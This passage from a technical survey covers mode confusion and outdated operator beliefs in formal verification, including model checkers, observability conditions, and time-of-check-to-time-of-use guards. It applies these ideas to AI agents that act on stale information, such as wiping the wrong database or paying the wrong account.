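Sébastien Combéfis and colleagues, who built on Degani and Heymann's work, defined a property called full control. They divide the events that the operator can see into commands, which the operator gives, and observations, which come from the machine. The machine can also make hidden internal changes. A mental model gives full control if two conditions hold after every sequence of commands and observations that both the machine and the mental model can follow:

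`commands(machine) = commands(mental model)`

`observations(machine) ⊆ observations(mental model)`

The operator must know exactly which commands are available. They must also be prepared for every observation the machine can produce, but may expect others that never come. The conditions differ because the operator chooses the commands but only receives the observations. For example, a caller needs to know which phone keys work, but can safely be ready for a busy tone that doesn't come.

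This definition combines parts of the other two. In Heymann and Degani's terms, a state is blocking if the machine accepts a command the operator doesn't know about, and augmenting if the operator expects a command the machine doesn't accept. For observations, Combéfis and colleagues follow the Bremen principle, so an operator's uncertainty about what the machine will do does not by itself count as a mismatch.

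A hidden change that removes a command can make every possible mental model fail. Suppose one visible history can leave the machine in either of two states, and a certain command works in only one of them. A mental model based on that history gives the same list of available commands for both states, so the list must be wrong for one of them. Training can't fix this, so the machine or its display has to change.

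Full control and failures refinement are of limited use for detecting outdated beliefs because both depend on the operator eventually being able to see a difference. Suppose the reset script in Rapoport's example reports success in the same words whichever database it empties. An AI agent that believes it is working on the development database runs the script and gets the success message it expects. It perceives nothing unexpected and the same commands remain available, so neither definition counts the sequence that destroyed the production data as a mismatch. A check for error states flags the problem before the script runs, as long as the analyst has put "set to development" and "set to production" in different specification classes. Bredereke and Lankenau's preliminary review should also catch it, but their formula alone would not.

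### Checks that use no separate mental model

All the definitions so far require the analyst to write down what the operator believes. Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead looks for features of the machine that tend to mislead people. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues link many new operator errors to designers who concentrate on how software turns inputs into outputs and on technical problems inside the computer.

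Leveson's list has six categories. The aircraft and devices discussed above provide an example of each:

| Design feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The A320 display used "-3.3" for an angle and "-33" for a vertical speed |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Pushing the transmission lever up from low speed leads sometimes to medium and sometimes to high |
| Indirect mode transition | The MD-88 autopilot enters altitude capture mode without a command from the pilot |
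| Lack of appropriate feedback | The remote control has no light to show its mode |
| Operator authority limits | An autopilot's protection system takes control and the pilot cannot override it |
| Unintended side effects | Turning the MD-88's vertical speed wheel cancels the capture |

Two of these features, indirect mode transitions and missing feedback, allow an operator's true belief to become false without the operator noticing. An analyst can therefore use the list to find places where outdated beliefs are likely to arise, but not to determine whether an operator will hold one at a particular moment, because the list does not represent beliefs.

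The list also flags features that turn out to be harmless. In Rushby's final MD-88 design, the autopilot still enters altitude capture mode by itself, an indirect mode transition, but Murphi found no mismatch because the change made no difference to whether the aircraft would level off. An analyst working from the list would have to judge whether the transition was harmless, but wouldn't have to guess a mental model, which is the weakest assumption in the other methods.

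Other researchers express design requirements as logical properties that software can check. For example, a property might require that modes change only when the pilot commands it. According to Bredereke and Lankenau's survey, Ricky Butler and colleagues looked for mode confusions in an aircraft's flight guidance system using a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. They did not model the pilot's beliefs separately.

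José Campos and Michael Harrison, in the same survey, also modelled only the machine, but wrote selected parts of the operator's mental model as formulas in temporal logic. Such formulas can state that something always holds or will eventually happen. The analyst can then test one expectation without describing everything the operator believes, although some expectations are awkward to write this way, as Rushby found with the MD-88 capture. A formula is also a fixed requirement, so it does not record what the operator currently believes about the mode.

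Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, separate two kinds of ambiguity in a specification. A system ambiguity allows two systems built from the same specification to behave differently. An interface ambiguity means the system does not effectively communicate its internal state to the driver. They found 23 transitions that violated determinism, the requirement that a given situation has only one outcome, and traced them to three major ambiguities. They also found 52 transitions that violated at least one interface property, at which a driver could lose track of the system's state. These counts do not measure how many transitions would leave a driver with a false belief that mattered to the task.

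Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, use a form of hazard analysis that goes beyond the machine to examine how people, software and organisations interact. They attribute mode confusion to inaccurate mental models that lead operators to take inappropriate actions, which then result in losses. The method can reveal causes that a state machine leaves out, such as a poor safety culture, but it does not search every sequence of events.

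The table compares the definitions and checks by what the analyst must provide and what each can find.

| Approach | What the analyst provides | What it flags | Can it flag correct rules with a wrong current state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heymann and Degani | Machine model, mental model, specification classes, and which events the display shows | Error, blocking and augmenting states | Yes, if an unobserved event caused the mismatch. No, if the operator missed a displayed event |
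| Bredereke and Lankenau | Machine behaviour, mental model, the operator's senses and beliefs about them, and what matters for safety | Perceived behaviour that is not a failures refinement of expected behaviour | Yes in the definition, if the operator can later perceive a difference. Their automated search assumes accurate senses |
| Combéfis and colleagues | Machine model and mental model, with events divided into commands, observations and hidden changes | Commands that do not match, and unexpected observations | Yes, if a hidden change affects later commands or observations |
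| Leveson's six categories | A specification that a reviewer can read | Design features that tend to mislead operators | No, but it flags hidden changes and poor feedback that can cause such beliefs |
| Butler and colleagues | Machine model and required properties | Violations of those properties | No, because the model contains no believed state |
| Campos and Harrison | Machine model and selected expectations written as formulas | Behaviour that violates an expectation | Not directly, because the formulas do not track the operator's current belief |

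## How can the analysis represent a belief that has gone out of date?

To represent an outdated belief, a composite model needs a variable for the actual state, a variable for the believed state, and an event that changes the actual state without changing the belief. Two values per variable are enough to show how such a belief causes harm and to compare ways of preventing that harm.

### A script that empties a database

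In a made-up example, similar to the configuration file in Rapoport's experiment, a script empties whichever database a setting selects. The setting can be dev, the development database, which is full of test data, or prod, the production database, which holds customers' records. The operator has to clear out the test data, and other people can change the setting.

The variable `actual` is the database that the setting names, and `believed` is the database that the operator thinks it names. The model has three rules:

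| Rule | When it can fire | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read | At any time | `believed` becomes equal to `actual` |
| Switch | At any time | `actual` changes to the other database, and `believed` stays the same |
| Wipe | When `believed` is dev | The script empties the database that `actual` names |

The operator understands the script perfectly and can be wrong only about the setting's current value. Switch changes the setting without updating the operator's belief, the reverse of Rushby's "whoops" rule, which flipped the pilot's belief and left the autopilot unchanged.

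The task begins when the operator reads the setting and finds dev, so the search starts at (dev, dev), where the first value is the actual target and the second is the believed one. A switch leads to (prod, dev), reading the setting then leads to (prod, prod), and another switch leads to (dev, prod), so all four pairs are reachable.

The safety requirement is that the script never empties prod. The shortest counterexample has three events:

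| Event | `actual` | `believed` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator reads the setting | dev | dev | The belief is true |
| Someone switches the setting | prod | dev | The belief is outdated |
| The operator runs the script | prod | dev | The script empties the production database |

The opposite mismatch, (dev, prod), is much less serious. The operator refuses to run the script although it would have been safe, and the test data stays where it is. Both mismatches violate an invariant that requires `believed` to equal `actual`, but only the dangerous one violates the safety requirement.

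### Three repairs

An analyst can test a repair by changing the rules and running the search again.

| Design | Reachable pairs | Can the script empty prod? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All four | Yes |
| The system announces every switch | (dev, dev) and (prod, prod) | No |
| Reading and wiping form one indivisible step | All four | No |
| The operator reads immediately before wiping | All four | Yes |

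If the system announces every switch, the switch rule changes both variables together and the belief is never wrong. This assumes that the operator takes in each announcement immediately and that no switch happens without one. If even one colleague can edit the setting silently, the model must include the original switch rule again, which makes all four pairs possible.

In the indivisible version, the script reads the setting and, only if it names dev, empties the database, all in one uninterruptible step. The operator's belief can still become outdated between uses, because the setting can change without the operator seeing it. But when the operator runs the script in (prod, dev), the script finds prod, stops and reports it, which also corrects the belief. The script is now safe to run whatever the operator believes, so the needless refusals also end. An invariant that required the belief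 to be true at all times would reject this safe design. Rushby met the same problem with the forgetful pilot, and solved it by checking the belief only after each pilot action.

Reading immediately before wiping is similar, but it leaves a gap between the read and the wipe. The analyst models it by allowing a wipe only if the operator's last action was a read. The search still returns the original counterexample of read, switch, wipe, because the rule restricts only the operator, and somebody else can always make the switch after the last read.

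The model has no clock, so a one-millisecond gap and a one-hour gap produce the same counterexample. The search can show that a wrong wipe is possible, but not how often one will happen.

### Beliefs that allow for several states

In the model so far, the operator always believes that the setting names one database. An analyst can instead let `believed` be a set of possibilities, which gives three beliefs: {dev}, {prod} and {dev, prod}. Reading the setting reduces the set to the value the operator saw. While the operator cannot see the setting, the set grows to include every value that an unobserved event could have produced. The operator runs the script only when the set is {dev}.

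Suppose the operator reads the setting, then waits for a manager's approval while a colleague switches it:

| Event | `actual` | An operator who assumes nothing has changed | An operator who allows for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator reads the setting | dev | {dev} | {dev} |
| A colleague switches it during the wait | prod | {dev} | {dev, prod} |
| The approval arrives | prod | Empties the production database | Looks at the setting again |

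Neither operator saw the switch, and both know how the script works, but only one knows that the reading may be out of date.

The operator who believes {dev, prod} passes the failures refinement check, as does the viewer who believes "TV or DVD", because neither outcome would be a surprise. Bredereke and Lankenau describe such a user as someone who "knows that he/she does not know". The operator who believes {dev} has ruled out something the machine can do, so under this definition the fault in an outdated belief is unjustified certainty.

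That suggests a stricter test than comparing the belief with the facts. Let `possible` be the set of all states that fit what the operator has observed, given the changes that could have happened out of sight. Two conditions then separate a true belief from a justified one:

- The belief is true if `actual ∈ believed`, meaning that the believed set contains the actual state.
- The belief is justified if `possible ⊆ believed`, meaning that the believed set contains every state that fits the observations.

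The actual state always fits the observations, so every justified belief is true, but a true belief may be unjustified. If nobody touches the setting during the wait, an operator who believes {dev} is right only by luck. A search for unjustified beliefs flags that state before anything has gone wrong, while a search for mismatches does not flag it.

An operator with the justified belief {dev, prod} still has to look before acting, because the two possibilities fall into different specification classes.

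Bredereke and Lankenau used this kind of change to remove a mode confusion from their wheelchair robot. The wheelchair avoids obstacles automatically, but its user cannot see behind them, and the rear of the chair swings outwards in a turn. In one counterexample, the user steers forward and to the right at full speed and sees an obstacle that is still at a safe distance. The wheelchair suddenly stops because of a closer obstacle outside the user's view. The user believes they are in control, but the wheelchair has entered its obstacle avoidance mode.

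The model of the user had assumed perfect vision. When Bredereke and Lankenau replaced this assumption with an accurate account of what the user can see, the confusion disappeared from the analysis, although the wheelchair had not changed. The modelled user now expected that the wheelchair might stop for no visible reason, which removes the surprise but does not help anyone steer around an obstacle they cannot see. Bredereke and Lankenau also proposed giving the user the missing information with a light that shows when the wheelchair is avoiding an obstacle.

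AI agents face a similar uncertainty when a tool call fails without a clear result. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines cases in which an action takes effect but the agent receives an error or a timeout. The justified belief is then {done, not done}. An agent that assumes "not done" may repeat the action, for example by paying a bill twice. The paper proposes a wrapper around the tool that checks whether the intended result already exists before allowing another attempt.

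Letting a belief include several possible states makes the model larger, because a machine with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible non-empty beliefs. Heymann and Degani's eight-state transmission would have 255, although their five-mode display reduces this to 31.

The other drawback is that an operator may never be sure enough to act. In the database example, a switch can happen at any moment, so the justified belief widens from {dev} to {dev, prod} as soon as the operator finishes reading. A perfectly careful operator would keep rereading the setting and never run the script. To get the work done, the operator needs an indivisible step that reads the setting and runs the script, a lock that stops others from changing the setting, or a decision about how long to trust a reading. If that period is too long, the operator can again believe {dev} when the setting is prod.

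### Working out the state from the display

To correct an outdated belief by looking again, an operator needs a display that shows enough to determine the system's current state. Control theorists call the ability to work out a system's state from what it shows observability. In *Immediate Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Application to User-Interface Design*, Oishi, Hwang and Tomlin call a system immediately observable if its current state can be determined from the current display together with the last or next event.

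For an operator who knows the last event, a display must meet three conditions:

- The operator can identify the starting state from its display.
- The display changes whenever an unobserved event changes the state.
- If the same event can lead to two different states, those states have different displays.

In one example, a machine has four states and two displays. States 1 and 4 show B, and states 2 and 3 show A. Event a can lead to state 1, 2 or 4. If the display then shows A, the machine must be in state 2. If it shows B, the machine could be in state 1 or 4, and the operator can work out which one it was only after a further event.

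This machine meets a weaker condition, eventual observability, which lets the operator reconstruct the state from a longer history. That can be too late if the operator is about to do something irreversible. In the database example, the operator might identify the target only by wiping it.

A status line that always shows the script's current target would make the database example immediately observable, but a display of the script's name would not.

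A designer can also use the conditions to calculate the smallest sufficient display. Oishi and colleagues consider five aircraft flying in formation that move between twelve arrangements on instructions from the lead aircraft. The pilot of one following aircraft needs to distinguish only six states, and the lead aircraft can identify these with four messages. Three of the six states share a message, and the pilot tells them apart by the last instruction received.

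This reduces communication but makes the pilot depend on memory. A pilot who missed or forgot the last instruction would have three possible meanings for the same message. The guarantee covers changes that the system hides, provided the display changes with them, but not instructions that the pilot fails to take in. Heymann and Degani's analysis has the same limit.

The task often doesn't require identifying the exact state. *Distributed Control and Stochastic Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, a research report on air traffic management, describes critical observability, which covers only a chosen subset of critical states. The researchers applied it to aircraft crossing a runway. In the database example, prod is the critical state, and the operator needs to recognise it before running the script.

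All of these conditions assume the operator can see the current display when deciding. An AI agent's record holds only past readings, so the harness would have to supply a new copy of the status line before each action. Even then, the setting could change while the model was writing its next command.

### Announcing the change or reminding the operator to look

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents use new information when the harness supplies it. In their simulated workplace, the application changes a value without notice after an agent sees it and before the agent acts on it. One task was to book a clinic appointment whose location changed, and the other was to approve an insurance claim after the policy's reimbursement limit had changed. The researchers varied what the application showed at the final review step and counted fully correct outcomes.

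| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder to check, with a link | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic task, the reminder corresponds to telling an operator that their belief should be a set of possible values, and giving the current value corresponds to announcing the change. The reminder barely helped, even though the agent could have found the answer by following one link. A designer therefore cannot assume that an agent told to doubt a fact will check it.

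Opus 5 did check for itself in the insurance task. The difference may come from the instructions, which referred explicitly to the policy in force at the time of approval in the insurance task but not in the clinic task. Showing the value also saved the agent some navigation, and the number of actions it could take was fixed, so Kadu and colleagues cannot attribute the whole gain to a corrected belief. The improvement for Sonnet 5 was significant in its own planned test, but not after correcting for all the tests in the study.

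Many of the changes that affect agents happen without notice. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that keep notes across sessions while the databases behind their tools change between sessions. In its opening example, an agent looks up the phone number of a user's friend, finds the matching payment account and stores it. The number later passes to someone else. When the user next asks the agent to pay the friend, the agent reuses its note and sends the money to a stranger.

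Agents that relied on their notes took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target after such changes, compared with one for agents that had no memory and solved each task from scratch. To prevent this, Ren and Zhang store each conclusion with the facts that support it, recorded as database queries and their answers. Before an agent reuses a note, software runs the queries again and rejects the note if an answer has changed. This check also reduced the wrong-target actions to one. After a change, agents with the check succeeded slightly more often than agents without memory (70.6% against 68.9%), at about a quarter less cost per success.

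The remedy puts a separate check before the action, as the operator does by reading before wiping. Ren and Zhang's databases changed only between sessions, so their experiment shows the value of rechecking old notes but does not test what happens when a database changes between the check and the action.

### The gap between checking and acting

Computer security researchers call this gap time-of-check to time-of-use. A program checks a condition and then acts as if it still held, although something may have changed in between. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 AI agent tasks that need at least two tool calls, in settings such as banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, an earlier call read something that a later call relied on staying the same. Lilienthal and Hong labelled these opportunities for error by hand from the sequence of calls and did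 not count actual damage.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences on an agent that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second defence was a state machine that tracked the agent's tool calls and stopped the agent when a risky pair came up. GPT-4o had classified the pairs using only the tools' descriptions, and the monitor caught just 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned. Lilienthal and Hong explain that the descriptions left out the user's request and the agent's plan, which their own labelling had taken into account.

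The remaining defence combined each risky pair of tools into a single tool, so the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. With all three defences, the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs for 66 tasks.

A gap of 0.08 seconds makes an accident much less likely, but a model checker would still return the counterexample "read, switch, wipe". To remove it, the designer must prevent other programs from changing the data between the fused tool's read and its wipe.

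Analysts can also assume away a short delay before the user notices a change in the system. Bredereke and Lankenau's model checker found a mode confusion in which a wheelchair user pushes the joystick forward and then moves it to the right before feeling the chair accelerate. Bredereke and Lankenau judged that human senses are fast enough to resolve this confusion at 6 km/h, and from then on assumed that the senses add no noticeable delay. This is reasonable for a slow wheelchair, but anyone who relies on the model checker finding no mode confusion needs to know about the assumption.

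Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the gap's effect in a working database. They wrote sixteen operations that an agent might perform on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. A second program changed the data at a chosen moment. When it always made its change inside the gap, software that checked a condition and then wrote to the database made unsafe changes in 45.5% of runs, exactly the same rate as software with no check. Software that checked the condition as part of the write made no unsafe changes.

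The separate check did much better when changes arrived at random times. With it, at most 0.2% of attempts led to unsafe changes, whereas the rate for writes without a check reached 66% in one of the busiest conditions. Like a model checker, the experiment with forced timing tests whether an error can happen, while the one with random timing measures how often it does. A rate of 0.2% might be acceptable for restarting a job, but not for emptying a production database.

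Putting the check and the write into one database command does not always close the gap between them. Zheng and colleagues tested a command that deletes a file only if no other record refers to it. The command correctly kept the file in all 100 trials in which another program had already saved a new reference. In 100 further trials, the other program was still saving the reference when the deletion began. The command read the data as it stood before the save and wrongly deleted the file every time. The errors stopped when both programs had to take the same lock before reading the data.

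A lock is less practical for an agent that waits hours for a person's approval. *Approved Too Late* (2026) points out that the action must be acceptable when the reviewer checks it, and the approval must still be valid when the system applies it.

### Which changes should stop the action?

Software that rechecks before acting has to decide which changes matter. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, give the example of an agent that proposes a refund of £80 under a limit of £100 and then waits for approval. Many databases give a record a new version number whenever any part of it changes, so a simple recheck compares version numbers. But the changes have different consequences for the refund:

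| Change during the wait | New version? | Is the refund still right? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes | Yes |
| The limit falls from £100 to £90 | Yes | Yes |
| The limit falls from £100 to £50 | Yes | No |
| Another worker issues the refund | Yes | No |

Lyu and colleagues call any change of version a version conflict, and call it a decision conflict only if it removes the justification for the action. In Heymann and Degani's terms, the states in which the refund is right form one specification class, the states in which it is wrong form another, and a decision conflict is a move from the first class to the second. Comparing version numbers puts every version in its own class, which is like requiring the driver in the transmission example to track all eight states.

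Zheng and colleagues compared three guards, which are checks that the database applies at the moment it writes data. One of their operations promotes a snapshot, a saved copy of some data. Promoting a snapshot is safe only if it has passed validation.

| Guard | When it blocks the write | Share of harmless changes after which it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Global guard | Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
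| Version guard | The record has a new version number | 80% |
| Condition guard | A condition that the action depends on is false | 0% |

None of the guards allowed an unsafe write under the conditions that the researchers had declared in advance, but they differed in how much safe work they stopped. If someone adds an audit note to the snapshot's record, the global and version guards block the promotion, while the condition guard allows it because the validation still holds. When sixteen other programs were making changes, and 70% of those changes were harmless, 77.8% of attempts completed safely under the condition guard, compared with 33.5% under the version guard and 3.5% under the global guard.

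Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern. A system that abandoned the plan after any version change discarded every action that was still valid, while one that rechecked only the affected conditions kept all the valid actions and released no invalid ones. However, their 210,000 runs repeated fifteen cases and used no language model. In both studies, the researchers wrote both the guard's conditions and the standard for judging it, so the perfect scores show that the mechanism works when somebody has listed the right conditions.

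When the list of conditions is incomplete, the condition guard becomes weaker than the version guard. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as granting someone access after the approval for it had expired. The condition guard allowed the unsafe write in every trial. The version guard blocked three of the five, because those changes also altered the record's version number. The other two involved separate tables, and all three guards missed them. An analyst makes the same mistake by putting a safe state and an unsafe state in the same specification class, and a search for error states would then pass a dangerous design. Treating every version as different blocks a lot of harmless work but gives some protection against conditions nobody thought of.

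Ren and Zhang accept a similar omission to save effort. To recheck which item ranks highest in a long list, their software can check the list's membership and the few leading items without reading every entry. It then misses an item that moves to the top from further down.

A version guard also depends on where its version number comes from. Zheng and colleagues tested one that used the number the model wrote in its request, and it allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. Suppose a model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its request. If someone then revokes the approval, the record moves to version 18, the numbers match and the write goes through. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote a different number from the one it had read. When the harness kept its own record of the version the model had read, the guard allowed no unsafe writes.

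Blocking an action does not by itself correct the belief behind it. Zheng and colleagues blocked requests from four small models in situations where no retry would have been safe, and varied the explanation:

| What the model learned after the block | Share of cases in which it tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
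| A required condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The guard would have stopped the retries as well. But a model that retries is still acting on the outdated belief, and it may later use that belief where there is no guard.

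## Which tools do this, and how large a system can they handle?

The database example has four pairs of actual and believed settings, few enough to check by hand. A real system can have millions, so analysts rely on software. The programs differ in what the analyst has to write, how much they automate, and what limits the size of the model.

### The tools

| Kind of tool | Examples | What the analyst writes | What limits it |
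|---|---|---|---|
| State explorer | Murphi, SMV, NuSMV, Spin | Variables, rules and a property | The number of states |
| Refinement checker | FDR | Two processes to compare, such as a machine and a mental model | The number of states |
| Theorem prover | PVS | Axioms and a theorem | The time of an expert who guides the proof |
| Solver-based checker | SAL | Rules that may include continuous quantities | The length of the run and the number of continuous quantities |
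| Front end | ADEPT, IVY, EOFM | A table, a control panel or an operator's task | The checker behind it |

State explorers differ in the properties they can check. Murphi can check invariants, such as "the operator never acts on a false belief". Spin can also check temporal logic formulas, so an analyst can require that the operator eventually corrects every false belief. NuSMV can also check what remains possible, such as "from every state, the operator can still reach a screen that shows the mode".

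Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, modeled the same aircraft flight guidance system in Murphi, SMV and Spin. They compared the tools' languages, how practical each tool is for finding mode confusion, and how well it traces an error and replays it for the analyst. They found that the tools' strengths complement one another, so they did not name a best one.

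When using a state explorer, the analyst is responsible for keeping the machine separate from the operator's beliefs. In Rushby's MD-88 model, one Murphi rule changes both, so the last repair assumed that the pilot knew about it. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, includes Bettina Buth's analysis of the same autopilot with FDR2, a version of FDR. Buth clearly separated the autopilot from the mental model. An analyst who does this can change the autopilot without changing the mental model, then compare the two to see whether pilots need to learn about the change.

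FDR also checks failures refinement, which the Bremen definition of mode confusion requires. For their wheelchair, Bredereke and Lankenau wrote 1,200 lines of CSP, the process language that FDR reads. They took the mental model from an interview with a user and worked out the machine's behaviour from its C++ code.

A theorem prover does not visit states one by one, so it won't necessarily run out of memory on a large model. But an expert has to guide the proof, and Bolton and colleagues consider a prover less likely to uncover a problem that nobody anticipated.

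SAL includes a checker for systems with continuous quantities such as speed. It uses a solver to search for runs, up to a chosen length, that violate the property, so longer runs may still violate it even if the search finds nothing. Rushby and colleagues used this kind of checker to reproduce a known problem with the speed protection of an older Airbus A320. At the time of Bolton and colleagues' 2013 review, methods for mixed discrete and continuous systems could handle about six continuous variables. If each quantity needs both an actual and a believed value, the limit is about three quantities.

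The front ends let the analyst write less formal logic, or none. In ADEPT, the analyst fills in a table and needs no knowledge of programming or formal methods. IVY offers templates for common requirements, such as "this action always produces visible feedback", and passes the result to NuSMV. In EOFM, the analyst describes the operator's task as a hierarchy of activities and actions, and a translator turns this description into input for SAL.

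In most of these tools, the analyst must represent a belief with ordinary variables or a second process. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) found only a few tools that can check statements about knowledge and belief directly. One is MCMAS, a checker for systems of several agents. In its logic, an operator knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state that looks the same to the operator as the current one.

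In the database example, an analyst could require that the script run only when the operator knows that the setting names dev. This is the previous section's test for a justified belief, expressed without a `believed` variable. Wang and Pinto point out that the logic unrealistically assumes operators know every consequence of what they know.

### Why the models grow

Each two-valued fact about a system doubles the number of possible states, and an operator's belief about that fact doubles it again. A model with n such facts has up to 4ⁿ pairs of actual and believed state. If the operator can also be unsure about each fact, the maximum is 6ⁿ.

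| Facts | System alone (2ⁿ) | With definite beliefs (4ⁿ) | With "I don't know" allowed (6ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 216 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 2.2 billion |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion | 3,700 trillion |

Even the 6ⁿ count leaves out beliefs that connect facts, such as "the two settings agree, but I don't know which value they have". If the operator's belief can be any set of possible states, five facts give 137 billion pairs of system state and belief.

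In 2002, Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states as routine. A model with twelve facts and a definite belief about each fits within that range, but one with twenty would have 1.1 trillion states, at least ten thousand times as many as those searches covered. Storing each state in the minimum 40 bits would take 5.5 terabytes of memory.

These figures are upper limits, and many combinations may never occur. Rushby's final MD-88 design reached only 7 of 16 possible combinations, and adding a forgetful pilot doubled that to 14. Outdated beliefs also increase the number of combinations that can occur. If operators see every change, their beliefs always match the system, and twelve facts give at most 4,096 pairs. If every fact can change unseen, all 16.8 million pairs can occur. Unobserved events are therefore among the things that most increase a model's size.

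Several techniques reduce the work without making the answer less accurate. Symbolic checkers such as NuSMV describe sets of states with one formula, so "the setting is prod" can stand for half the states in a model. Other checkers try two events in only one order if neither affects the other. That doesn't help with outdated beliefs, because an operator who reads a setting before it changes has a different belief from one who reads it afterwards.

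Because of techniques like these, the number of states does not predict how long a search will take, and no single number describes the largest system the tools can handle. Bolton and colleagues say only that model checking is still limited in the size of system it can handle. They add that models containing both a machine and a mental model scale worse than models of the interface alone, and that the published examples have been fairly simple or abstract.

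A model of the operator's task adds variables to the search, but it can also rule out actions that the task never calls for. Bolton and Bass found that this sometimes reduced the total number of states. The number of states also depends on how the tool encodes the task. EOFM's original translator gave every activity and every action a variable with three values (ready, executing or done), so a task with four activities and six actions has up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

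A later translator derives the state of most activities from the actions they contain. If it can do this for all four activities, only the six action variables remain, with up to 729 combinations. Activities that can repeat, or that have their own condition for finishing, may still need a variable. The smaller model is just as accurate because the translator removes only duplicate information.

### What abstraction can hide

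Most reductions in size come from abstraction, which means leaving detail out of the model. Rushby's autopilot model leaves out the altitudes, which adds behaviour and so could cause only false alarms. An abstraction that removes behaviour can hide a real fault.

Suppose an AI agent manages twenty servers, each either in use or idle, and may shut down only idle ones. If the model includes the agent's belief about each server, it has up to 1.1 trillion pairs of actual and believed states. Because the servers all work the same way, an analyst might model just one, which leaves four pairs. The smaller model can still show the agent shutting down a server that has come back into use since the agent last checked. It can't show the agent shutting down server 7 in the belief that it is server 12, because the model has only one server. To find that context misattribution, the analyst needs at least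 two servers and a variable for the one the agent believes it is working on.

A model can also pass because it was written incorrectly. If two rules contradict each other, they may leave the model with no possible behaviour, and every requirement of the form "this never happens" then holds. Campos, Sousa and colleagues guarded against this in *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench* by also checking the opposite of some requirements that had passed. If a requirement and its opposite both pass, the model has no possible behaviour.

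### Models built from a manual and a standard

Campos and colleagues' study shows the size of a realistic interface model. They modelled one of the workstations that prepare and test a Brazilian satellite launcher, working from its operation manual without access to the software. The model covers navigation between all 23 of the workstation's panels, but it includes the contents of only four, with four system variables such as voltages and relay states.

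The model took 490 lines and had about 8 million reachable states, and NuSMV could check the properties the researchers describe in under five minutes. Each extra variable added only about 50 lines but made the checks substantially slower. The model doesn't include the operator's mental model, and adding the operator's belief about each variable would have further increased the number of states.

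Building the model took much longer than running it. Campos and colleagues report that a master's student spent six months on this workstation, a second workstation and several alternative models. Much of that time went into studying the manual and comparing ways to build the model.

One search returned a sequence in which a reading turned red during an alert, which contradicted the researchers' understanding of the manual. The manual did not properly cover alerts on non-critical readings, so an operator trained on it could be surprised. Another search concerned the button that opens a panel. The button turns yellow when a reading on that panel raises an alert, but if it is already yellow, a second alert does not change its colour. An operator who relied on the colour could keep the outdated belief that there was only one alert. There is also a beep, but operators can turn it off. The operators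 explained that the button is only meant as a general call for attention, so the researchers did not treat this as a fault.

Byrnes and Sturton built their model from ISO 15622:2018, a published standard for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. They counted violations in this model but did not treat every ambiguity as a defect, because a car that reported every internal change would give the driver too much information.

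In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, Byrnes and Sturton first use a model with discrete states to list every instance of four design flaws that contribute to mode confusion. They then model eight driving scenarios with real-valued quantities to find which of those instances could have consequences on the road. Both searches stay manageable because the exhaustive search leaves out the physics, which is modeled only for the eight scenarios.

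### Checkers for AI agent workflows

Many developers build AI agents as workflow graphs. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and each edge leads to a possible next step. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts these graphs from four common frameworks and checks them before the agent runs. In one example, a developer has forgotten to connect the step that drafts an email to the step that sends it. The program finds the dead end and prints the path to it.

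Agentproof makes six checks on the shape of a graph, such as whether every step can eventually reach an exit. It also checks rules about order, such as "after drafting an email, the agent must get a human review". To check these rules, it pairs each node with the state of a small state machine, much as a composite model pairs a machine with a mental model. But this state machine tracks how far the agent has complied with a rule, not what the agent believes.

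The checks on a graph's shape took about 105 milliseconds for synthetic graphs with 5,000 nodes. The 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote as a benchmark had between 5 and 12 nodes. The checks are fast partly because the nodes leave out details. For example, a "run the reset script" node doesn't record which database the script will empty. If the model also tracked twelve two-valued facts and the agent's beliefs about them, 5,000 nodes would become up to 84 billion states.

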